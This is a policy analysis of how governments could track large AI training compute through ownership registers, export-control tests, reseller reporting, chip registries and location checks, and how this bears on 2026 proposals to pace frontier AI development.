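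The proposal would also confirm that banks may ask about immigration status and permission to work where other risks justify it. Banks could no longer accept an individual taxpayer number in place of a Social Security number. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). The law firm sees little value in repeatedly asking a customer the same questions.

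Asking a customer more than once who owns it can reveal a change of owner. Suppose somebody forms a company, opens a bank account for it, and sells the company to an AI developer two years later. If the new owner opens a second account to pay for chips, the bank may rely on the old answers unless it learns of the sale. The compute provider has even less information, because it knows that its customer has a bank account but can't see the bank's file.

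### Who may look at the European registers?

The EU went much further towards openness, then partly retreated. A 2018 directive required member states to let the public see who owned companies. In November 2022, in a case from Luxembourg, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this interfered too much with owners' privacy and the protection of their personal data. Luxembourg, the Netherlands and several other countries closed their registers to the public within days.

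The court accepted that journalists and campaigners who work on money laundering have a legitimate interest in the data. A 2024 directive gave member states until July 2026 to provide access to people with such an interest, including academics. It also covers people who are about to do business with a company and want to avoid a link to money laundering. A cloud provider might qualify on that ground, but the directive doesn't list finding hidden AI training as a legitimate interest.

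A new EU regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027, changes the ownership test from more than 25% to 25% or more. It also lets the European Commission lower the threshold, normally to 15% or less, for types of company that pose a higher risk. Governments must give the registers power to check the information companies submit. The Commission could apply a lower threshold to companies that rent very large amounts of computing if it decided they posed such a risk, but that would stretch the purpose of the regulation, which is about money laundering and terrorist financing.

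Since 2016, anyone has been able to search Britain's beneficial-ownership register for free to find the people who hold more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, or who have significant influence over it.

| | United States | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports to the register | Foreign companies registered in a US state | Companies formed in the EU and some foreign ones | Most companies |
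| Ownership test | 25% or more | More than 25%, then 25% or more from July 2027 | More than 25% |
| Owners left out | Americans | Those below the threshold without control | Those below the threshold without control |
| Who can search | Investigators and some financial firms | Authorities, firms with anti-laundering duties, people with a legitimate interest | Anyone |

### How accurate are the registers?

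In its first years, Britain's register of beneficial owners accepted almost any entry. *The Companies We Keep* (2018), a report by the campaign group Global Witness, found about 4,000 listed owners under the age of two, including one who had not yet been born. Five people were listed as controlling more than 6,000 companies between them. More than 335,000 companies declared no beneficial owner, which may have been true for many of them, since a company may have no one who owns more than 25%, the threshold for reporting.

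Also that year, Kevin Brewer became the first person convicted of filing false information with the British registry. He had registered companies in the names of politicians without their knowledge to show how easy it was, and had then told them.

New directors and owners have had to verify their identity since 18 November 2025, and existing ones had to do so over the following year. The checks would stop Brewer's stunt and the registration of toddlers. They wouldn't stop someone with a real passport from agreeing to pose as the owner, because the registry verifies that the person exists, but not that the shares are really theirs.

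Trusts and gaps in the law can keep owners hidden even when nobody lies. Britain has a separate register for foreign companies that own land there. Advani, Poux, Powell-Smith and colleagues found in *Catch Me If You Can* (2023) that information about the beneficial owners was missing or closed to the public for 71% of the roughly 152,000 properties held by such companies.

Registers can still deter people. Scottish limited partnerships, which money launderers had used heavily, had to start naming their controllers in 2017. Global Witness found that new registrations had fallen by about 80% from their peak at the end of 2015. The fall began before the rule took effect, so bad publicity may also have contributed, and some of the people who stopped using Scottish partnerships presumably went elsewhere.

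### Emails from imaginary consultants

The best evidence on how easily someone can get an anonymous company comes from a field experiment that Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman describe in *Global Shell Games* (2014). Posing as consultants, the researchers sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms that set up companies for other people, in 182 countries. Each email asked for help forming a company and said the customer wanted confidentiality. International standards require such firms to find out who their customers are.

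The researchers randomly varied the emails. In the standard version, the sender was a citizen of a rich country with little corruption. In other versions, the sender was from a country known for corruption and worked in government procurement, or was from a country associated with terrorism and worked for a charity in Saudi Arabia. Some emails mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them, and in some the sender offered to pay extra to avoid giving identity documents.

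In 48% of replies, the firms didn't ask for proper identification, and in 22% they didn't ask for any identity documents. If 22% is typical, a customer needs four or five replies on average to find a firm that doesn't ask for identity documents. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain.

Telling firms about the rules didn't make them more likely to comply, even when the email mentioned penalties. Offering more money made them noticeably less likely to ask for certified documents. The terrorism version of the email drew fewer replies and fewer offers of an anonymous company, but some firms were still willing to help.

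The researchers never completed a purchase, so some firms might have asked for documents later. A firm that ignored an email may have been politely refusing or may have been busy. The emails are also more than a decade old. But the researchers varied the emails at random, which makes the comparisons between versions convincing. The results on money and rules matter most for compute.

Like these firms, small resellers compete for customers, earn money from each one and lose business if they ask awkward questions, so sending them guidance on know-your-customer rules probably won't be enough. A regulator could copy the experiment cheaply by asking several hundred resellers for 2,000 H100s in the name of a newly formed company and recording what each one asks. This would test the resellers' checks directly, which their annual certificates can't do.

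### The 50% test in export control

US export controls have their own ownership test. BIS keeps the Entity List of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with certain goods. A company on the list could often avoid the restrictions by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. On 30 September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which automatically applies the same restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies on the list.

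The rule adds up the stakes of different listed owners. The compliance-data company Kharon gives an example in which one listed company owns 35% of Company C and another owns 15%. Together they own 50%, so C is restricted. If C owns half of Company D, D is restricted too. Multiplication would give the listed companies only 25% of D, but the rule treats C as if it were listed when it calculates D's ownership. Alice's 60% chain wouldn't avoid this rule.

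The rule considers ownership but not control, so the automatic restriction doesn't apply when a listed company owns 49% of a customer, even if it can choose every director. Exporters must still treat a large minority stake as a warning sign and investigate. If they know that a listed company owns part of a customer but can't establish how much, they need a licence. The restrictions also extend to a listed company's subsidiaries but not to its parent.

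BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of the trade truce with China. Its Federal Register notice estimated that the pause would spare exporters only 245 licence applications, so reducing paperwork can't have been the main reason. The rule was due to return automatically on 10 November 2026, but the day before, BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Bessent had signalled the extension in September, citing talks on a wider agreement with China.

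The controls on advanced chips ask a different question, namely where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. They apply whether or not anyone has blacklisted the company. The law blog CM Trade Law advises exporters to trace customers' ultimate owners wherever those customers operate, since a Singapore address says little about a parent in Shenzhen. The two tests catch different companies:

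| Customer based in Singapore | 50% test, if in force | Headquarters or ultimate-parent test |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary of an unlisted company in Shenzhen | Misses it | Catches it |
| Owned 30% and 20% by two blacklisted Chinese companies, otherwise by Singaporeans | Catches it | Probably misses it |
| Owned 45% by a blacklisted Chinese company that chooses the directors | Misses it, but exporters must investigate | Depends on what BIS counts as a parent |
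| Independent company working under contract for a Shenzhen developer | Misses it | Misses it |

For chips, the headquarters test is the more useful of the two, because many capable Chinese developers aren't on any blacklist. Using both would catch some clients that one test alone would miss, but neither can identify the client in the last row.

### When the user owns nothing

Suppose Harbour Labs, a real company in Virginia, signs a contract with an AI developer. It rents 32,500 H100s for 90 days, trains a 10^26 FLOP model to the developer's design, hands over the parameters and deletes its own copy. Harbour truthfully reports its ownership to its cloud provider. The developer now has a frontier model but appears in no ownership record, because it owns no shares in Harbour and appoints none of its directors.

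Beneficial-ownership rules work against money laundering, to the extent that they do, because launderers want their money back and so need some claim on the company that holds it. That claim can leave traces. An AI developer needs no lasting claim on the company that trains its model, because it can copy the trained model and keep it. At 16 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model is a 2-terabyte file, which a 10-gigabit-per-second link can transfer in under half an hour.

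Even ordinary rentals separate the owner of the chips from their user. When Tencent arranged to use 15,000 B200 chips through a Japanese cloud company, officials could have learned nothing about Tencent from a perfect record of that company's shareholders.

A compute register therefore has to record whom the customer is doing the work for, as well as who owns the customer. Some laws already take this into account. The EU's AI Act treats a company as a model's provider if it has someone else develop the model and puts it on the market under its own name. BIS's November 2026 rule covers computing provided "to or for" companies with Chinese headquarters or parents, as Morrison Foerster describe it. Even while the Affiliates Rule is suspended, BIS warns that exporters are likely to break the law if they deal with an agent or front company acting for a blacklisted company. California's SB 53 is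 less clear about whether a client who ordered the training counts as having trained the model.

The most useful question would probably be who will receive the model's parameters. A provider or regulator could also ask who is paying and who chose the training data and design. Harbour's managers would know the answers, and prosecutors could use a false one against them.

Officials would find the answers harder to check than a claim about shares, since no country keeps a public register of AI training contracts. They would have to compare Harbour's answers with its bank payments, the accounts that logged in to the chips, and where it sent the finished file. Harbour could give the client's name only to the regulator, so that cloud companies that compete with the client don't learn its plans.

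Contract work is common and mostly harmless. Consultancies fine-tune models for banks and hospitals every day, and requiring all of them to name their clients would repeat the mistake of the $10,000 cash-reporting rule, which generates many reports about harmless activity. Asking who the client is makes sense only for very large jobs.

Timing is a harder problem. Harbour might train a model at its own risk, truthfully report that the work is for itself, and sell the parameters to a developer the week after training ends. The register would identify that developer only if it required a new report whenever a large model changed owners, even when the chips had long since gone to another customer.

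## How could capacity be tracked through resale?

When a developer buys computing through several companies, each seller has an accurate record of its own sales, but nobody has a record of the total. Commodity regulators, banks and company registers have each solved part of this problem, and a government could combine their methods into one reporting system for compute. AI researchers have already proposed parts of such a system, and the rest could be based on financial rules.

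### Parts of a reporting system

The government would give every large customer one number, which the customer would give to every company it rents chips from. A customer working for a client would give the client's number too. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a similar system, in which cloud providers would log all use under a verified user's identity and refuse large amounts of computing to anyone they hadn't verified. In that proposal, though, each provider would have only its own logs. The idea of using the same number with every provider comes from the SEC's register of large stock traders.

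Resellers would have to pass the number up the chain, along with the hours, the type of chip and the contract under which they obtained the chips. This requirement is modeled on the travel rule for bank payments. The reseller's software would encrypt the number so that only the government could read it, which would protect the reseller's customer list. The chip owner would see whether the hours came with a number, but not whose it was, and could stop supplying a reseller whose hours often came without one.

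Officials would then add up the hours of all companies under common control over the past twelve months. Commodity regulators add up whole groups, whereas Egan and Heim proposed a running total for each customer at each provider. A rolling period avoids the AI Diffusion Rule's weakness at the turn of the year. Officials would also have to convert different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want AI companies to publish the conversion ratios they use.

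A single body would need to receive the reports from every provider. Seferis and Fist assume something similar in their detection scheme. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests auditing how much capacity cloud providers supply to their customers. It calls the method novel and rates its effectiveness as medium.

The body could also check that each reseller's purchases match its sales. Suppose a reseller bought 50 million GPU-hours and reports that it sold 44 million and left 4 million idle. The missing 2 million are enough for about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the reseller would have to explain them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes the same kind of check, called compute accounting, for whole data centres.

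Splitting orders to avoid a report would be an offence, modelled on the American banking law against splitting cash transactions for the same purpose. AI researchers have described how developers might split their computing.

Customers who used less than 700,000 H100-hours in twelve months would be exempt. That much computing costs $1.6 million to $2.5 million at the prices given earlier and yields 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Egan and Heim also proposed exempting small customers, but with a threshold about twenty times higher. Under the scheme described here, officials would start asking questions only when a group reached 7 million hours, or 10^25 FLOP.

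### Buying 40 million GPU-hours

Suppose three American companies train one model together over 180 days. Alder is the developer and owns 80% of its subsidiary, Beech. Cedar is an independent contractor that follows Alder's instructions to generate attempts for reinforcement learning, which can be done on scattered chips. All the chips are H100s in the United States.

| Buyer | Seller | Owner of the chips | GPU-hours |
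|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Reseller 1 | Cloud A | 18 million |
| Beech | Reseller 2 | Cloud B | 14 million |
| Cedar | An online marketplace | 60 small firms | 8 million |
| All three | | | 40 million |

The rent is between $94 million and $141 million. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, training the model takes 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above Europe's threshold but below California's.

| | What it can see today | What it would see under the design |
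|---|---|---|
| Clouds A and B | Hours supplied to their resellers | The same hours, with encrypted customer numbers |
| Resellers 1 and 2 | Their own customer's name and hours | Also whether the customer's number is valid |
| Marketplace | Perhaps an email address, a prepaid balance and 8 million hours | Cedar's number and, if Cedar is honest, Alder's |
| Small owners | The hours their own machines ran | No change |
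| European Commission, if Alder sells the model there | The figure Alder reports | Also the 40 million hours, if the US shares them |
| Reporting body | Does not exist | 40 million hours used by one group |

The speed of reporting matters too. If the companies use the chips at a steady rate, their combined total passes 7 million hours on day 32, while Alder's own total doesn't until day 70. With monthly reports, the body would see 6.7 million hours after 30 days, just under the level, and wouldn't learn that the total had passed it until after day 60. With weekly reports, it would find out after 35 days. Having resellers report large reservations when they sign them would be better still, because officials could then ask about the project before training started.

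The design depends on Cedar telling the truth, because no ownership record connects it to Alder. If Cedar lies, the body still sees 32 million hours for Alder and Beech, and Cedar's 8 million are enough by themselves to prompt questions. But if Alder hired twelve contractors instead of one, each could use 667,000 hours and stay exempt. Those 8 million hours would then be missing from the reports unless an employee or an email revealed the arrangement.

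Even a complete report would show how many hours Alder used, but not how many operations it ran. Depending on utilisation and precision, 40 million hours could fall on either side of California's threshold. The report also wouldn't show whether Alder had trained one model or ten, so officials would have to ask Alder for its job logs. Reporting would still be a big improvement, because officials can't ask today if they don't know that Alder is doing anything large.

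### Counting the chips themselves

Resellers can leave sales out of their reports. Officials would therefore also want ways of counting capacity that don't depend on contracts, although none of these methods identifies who is renting a chip.

| Method | Maturity in late 2026 | Cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Proposed, with some of the data in export records | Mostly staff and record-keeping | Renters, and older chips that nobody registered |
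| Location checks | Prototype on the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own | Under $1 million for software, plus $2.5–12.5 million a year for servers | Renters, and chips that aren't yet installed |
| Usage meters | Research designs | New chip designs, or sensors in each data centre | Renters, and chips already sold without meters |
| Satellite and power data | Usable for large sites | Low for a known site, higher for a wide search | Tenants, and small or shared sites |

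A chip registry would list each chip's serial number and owner and record every sale and scrapping. The easiest place to begin is the factory, since Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN (2025). Following the chips after that is harder because the few large distributors that handle Nvidia's chips sell through many small resellers around the world, according to Avellar and Grunewald.

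The registry would help track resale mainly by showing how many hours each owner could have sold. If Cloud A has 30,000 H100s, they can run for at most 130 million GPU-hours in 180 days, and the reports should account for all of those hours, including idle time.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* argues that registries work especially well against training spread over many sites, because such training is less efficient and so needs more chips. But newer methods can combine different kinds of chip in one run, so a developer could add old, unregistered chips to registered ones.

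Owners can also lie about which chips they have. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, dummy servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers stood in for the missing machines, and one of the men posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest catching this kind of fraud by asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. If 5% of an owner's chips are missing, a request for 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The disruption should be small, because data centres already replace faulty chips. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips, about 0.45% needed replacing each year.

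Location checks work by timing a chip's reply to a message:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a message.
2. The chip replies, using a secret key that identifies it.
3. The server measures how long the reply took.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A reply within 5 milliseconds shows that the chip is much closer to the server. Avellar and Grunewald warn that owners could distort the timing by sending signals by a longer route or over private high-speed links, and that hackers could take over the servers.

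Congress may soon require such checks. The Chip Security Act, which a House committee approved unanimously in March 2026, would make the Commerce Secretary require location verification for exported AI chips. The bill would allow verification by inspection, company statements or signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The semiconductor industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

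*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. The Chip Security Act is probably one of them, since it was among three chip-security bills under consideration in November.

Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing a location check that measures the delay in communication between a chip and Nvidia's servers. The check will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. But Nvidia's software for managing fleets of chips is optional, so an owner who wants to avoid the check can choose not to install it. Location checks mainly defend against smuggling. In the Alder case, they would correctly show that every chip was in the United States.

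A tamper-resistant usage meter would help more with tracking compute, because a reseller couldn't report fewer hours than the meter recorded. Commercial chips don't have a meter that an outsider can trust. Sensors outside the chip can count active chip-hours, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that these sensors offer no simple way to tell how fast a chip is computing.

Even a perfect count of operations could differ from the developer's own figure, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. An inspector would have to account for the repeated work before accusing the developer of hiding compute.

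Satellites and electricity records can reveal large undeclared data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that infrared images can detect them by their heat. These methods suit a search for one site with 32,500 H100s, which draws about 35 megawatts. They are less suited to finding the Alder group, which uses only about 9,300 chips, drawing 10 megawatts in total, and shares its buildings with other customers. They are also less suited to finding the 60 small firms that supply Cedar, because each devotes only about 31 chips to it, which use as much power as 27 American homes.

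Nor can satellite images show how the chips at a known site are divided between its owner and its tenants.

### Cost, flight, secrecy and power

Most small providers would have little to report. A provider with fewer than 80 H100s can't supply 700,000 hours in a year, so none of its customers could reach the reporting level through it alone. A provider with 500 H100s could have at most six customers who reach that level. Marketplaces would report for the small owners who sell through them. Resellers would still have to change their billing systems and check who controls their largest customers, which would cost small companies more relative to their size, as similar requirements do for small banks.

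Developers might move to foreign clouds to avoid the reports. The US could make reporting a condition of selling chips to foreign data centres, much as the remote-access rule uses licences. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS can fine foreign resellers of American chips without another government's help, but that tracing the chips through a foreign company's records may be impractical without that help. The US could also require American developers to report what they rent abroad, as it already requires Americans to report foreign bank accounts. A developer willing to lie could still use a foreign provider that doesn't need to buy more chips.

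Commercial secrecy is a fair concern, because a rival who saw Alder's monthly hours could tell when Alder had started a large project. The encrypted number would have to look different in every report, or Cloud A could follow one big customer of Reseller 1 from month to month. The reporting body would also be a target for hackers. It could store codes instead of names, as the stock-trading database now does, and it wouldn't need any software, data or model parameters.

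Government overreach is harder to guard against. A system that identifies every large user of computing could also help a government cut off a company it disliked. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* links identity checks to licences and to a way of pausing AI development. Officials also stretch their existing powers. IAPS describes a letter in which the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic that it needed a licence to transfer two of its models to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. The letter relied on controls for military-intelligence users, and Anthropic shut off access to the models. A reporting law should therefore let the reporting body count capacity and ask questions, but leave any power to stop a customer to a separate agency whose decisions a court can review.

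### What the 2026 pacing plans would need

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development (Fortune, 2026). The letter didn't settle how to do this. In November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knew what pacing meant in practice.

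Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the signatories, has set out a more detailed plan. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. In November he added mandatory risk assessments and testing, government power to block dangerous training, and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help develop its successors.

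Evaluators inside Anthropic or OpenAI could read the job logs, which are better evidence than a reseller's bills. They could also enforce the waiting period, which depends on the model doing the research rather than the number of GPU-hours used. But they can't inspect a company that nobody knows about. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports Amodei's warning that a single company breaking ranks could endanger everyone. Amodei's plan therefore needs something like the reporting body to find developers that should have evaluators but don't.

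Amodei also wants to block China's remote access to data centres. This would require customer numbers that identify each customer's ultimate parent, and resellers would have to pass those numbers on in every country with large numbers of American chips.

Plans that limit compute directly would need much more from the system. According to Parekh, Amodei had considered limiting the compute used for research into new capabilities, but now prefers to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, prefers the compute limits. Amodei's approach rewards companies for making models safer, but a compute limit leaves less room for argument about how dangerous a model is.

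Dean and Larsen, whose proposal Lifland supports, propose that companies log every job and publish a breakdown of their compute use every two weeks, with an outside auditor checking the figures. They model a 15% cap on capabilities research and list using compute outside the company as one way to cheat. Suppose a company declares 100 million GPU-hours, 15 million of them for capabilities research. If it secretly uses another 10 million for that research through a contractor, the true share is 25 million out of 110 million, or 23%. An auditor who saw only the company's logs would miss this, but comparing them with resellers' reports might reveal it.

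Dean and Larsen think thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. For the largest companies, 6% is still a lot of computing. OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025 could supply about 1.27 billion H100-hours a month, and 6% of that is 76 million, enough for a 10^26 FLOP run.

A company could also buy the results of computing done by someone else. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers requiring companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers. It warns that a customer could use that service to generate training data and send it back to the company, and suggests that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside. Reports of GPU-hours wouldn't reveal such a purchase, because the computing would correctly be recorded as serving customers. Auditors would have to check what the company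 bought as well as what compute it rented.

An international agreement would require countries to combine their totals, because otherwise a developer could split a training run between them. The think tank IFP recommends that the US use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. The two governments might exchange only each large group's total hours, not the underlying contracts, but each would still need a way to check the other's figures, such as chip registries and inspections.
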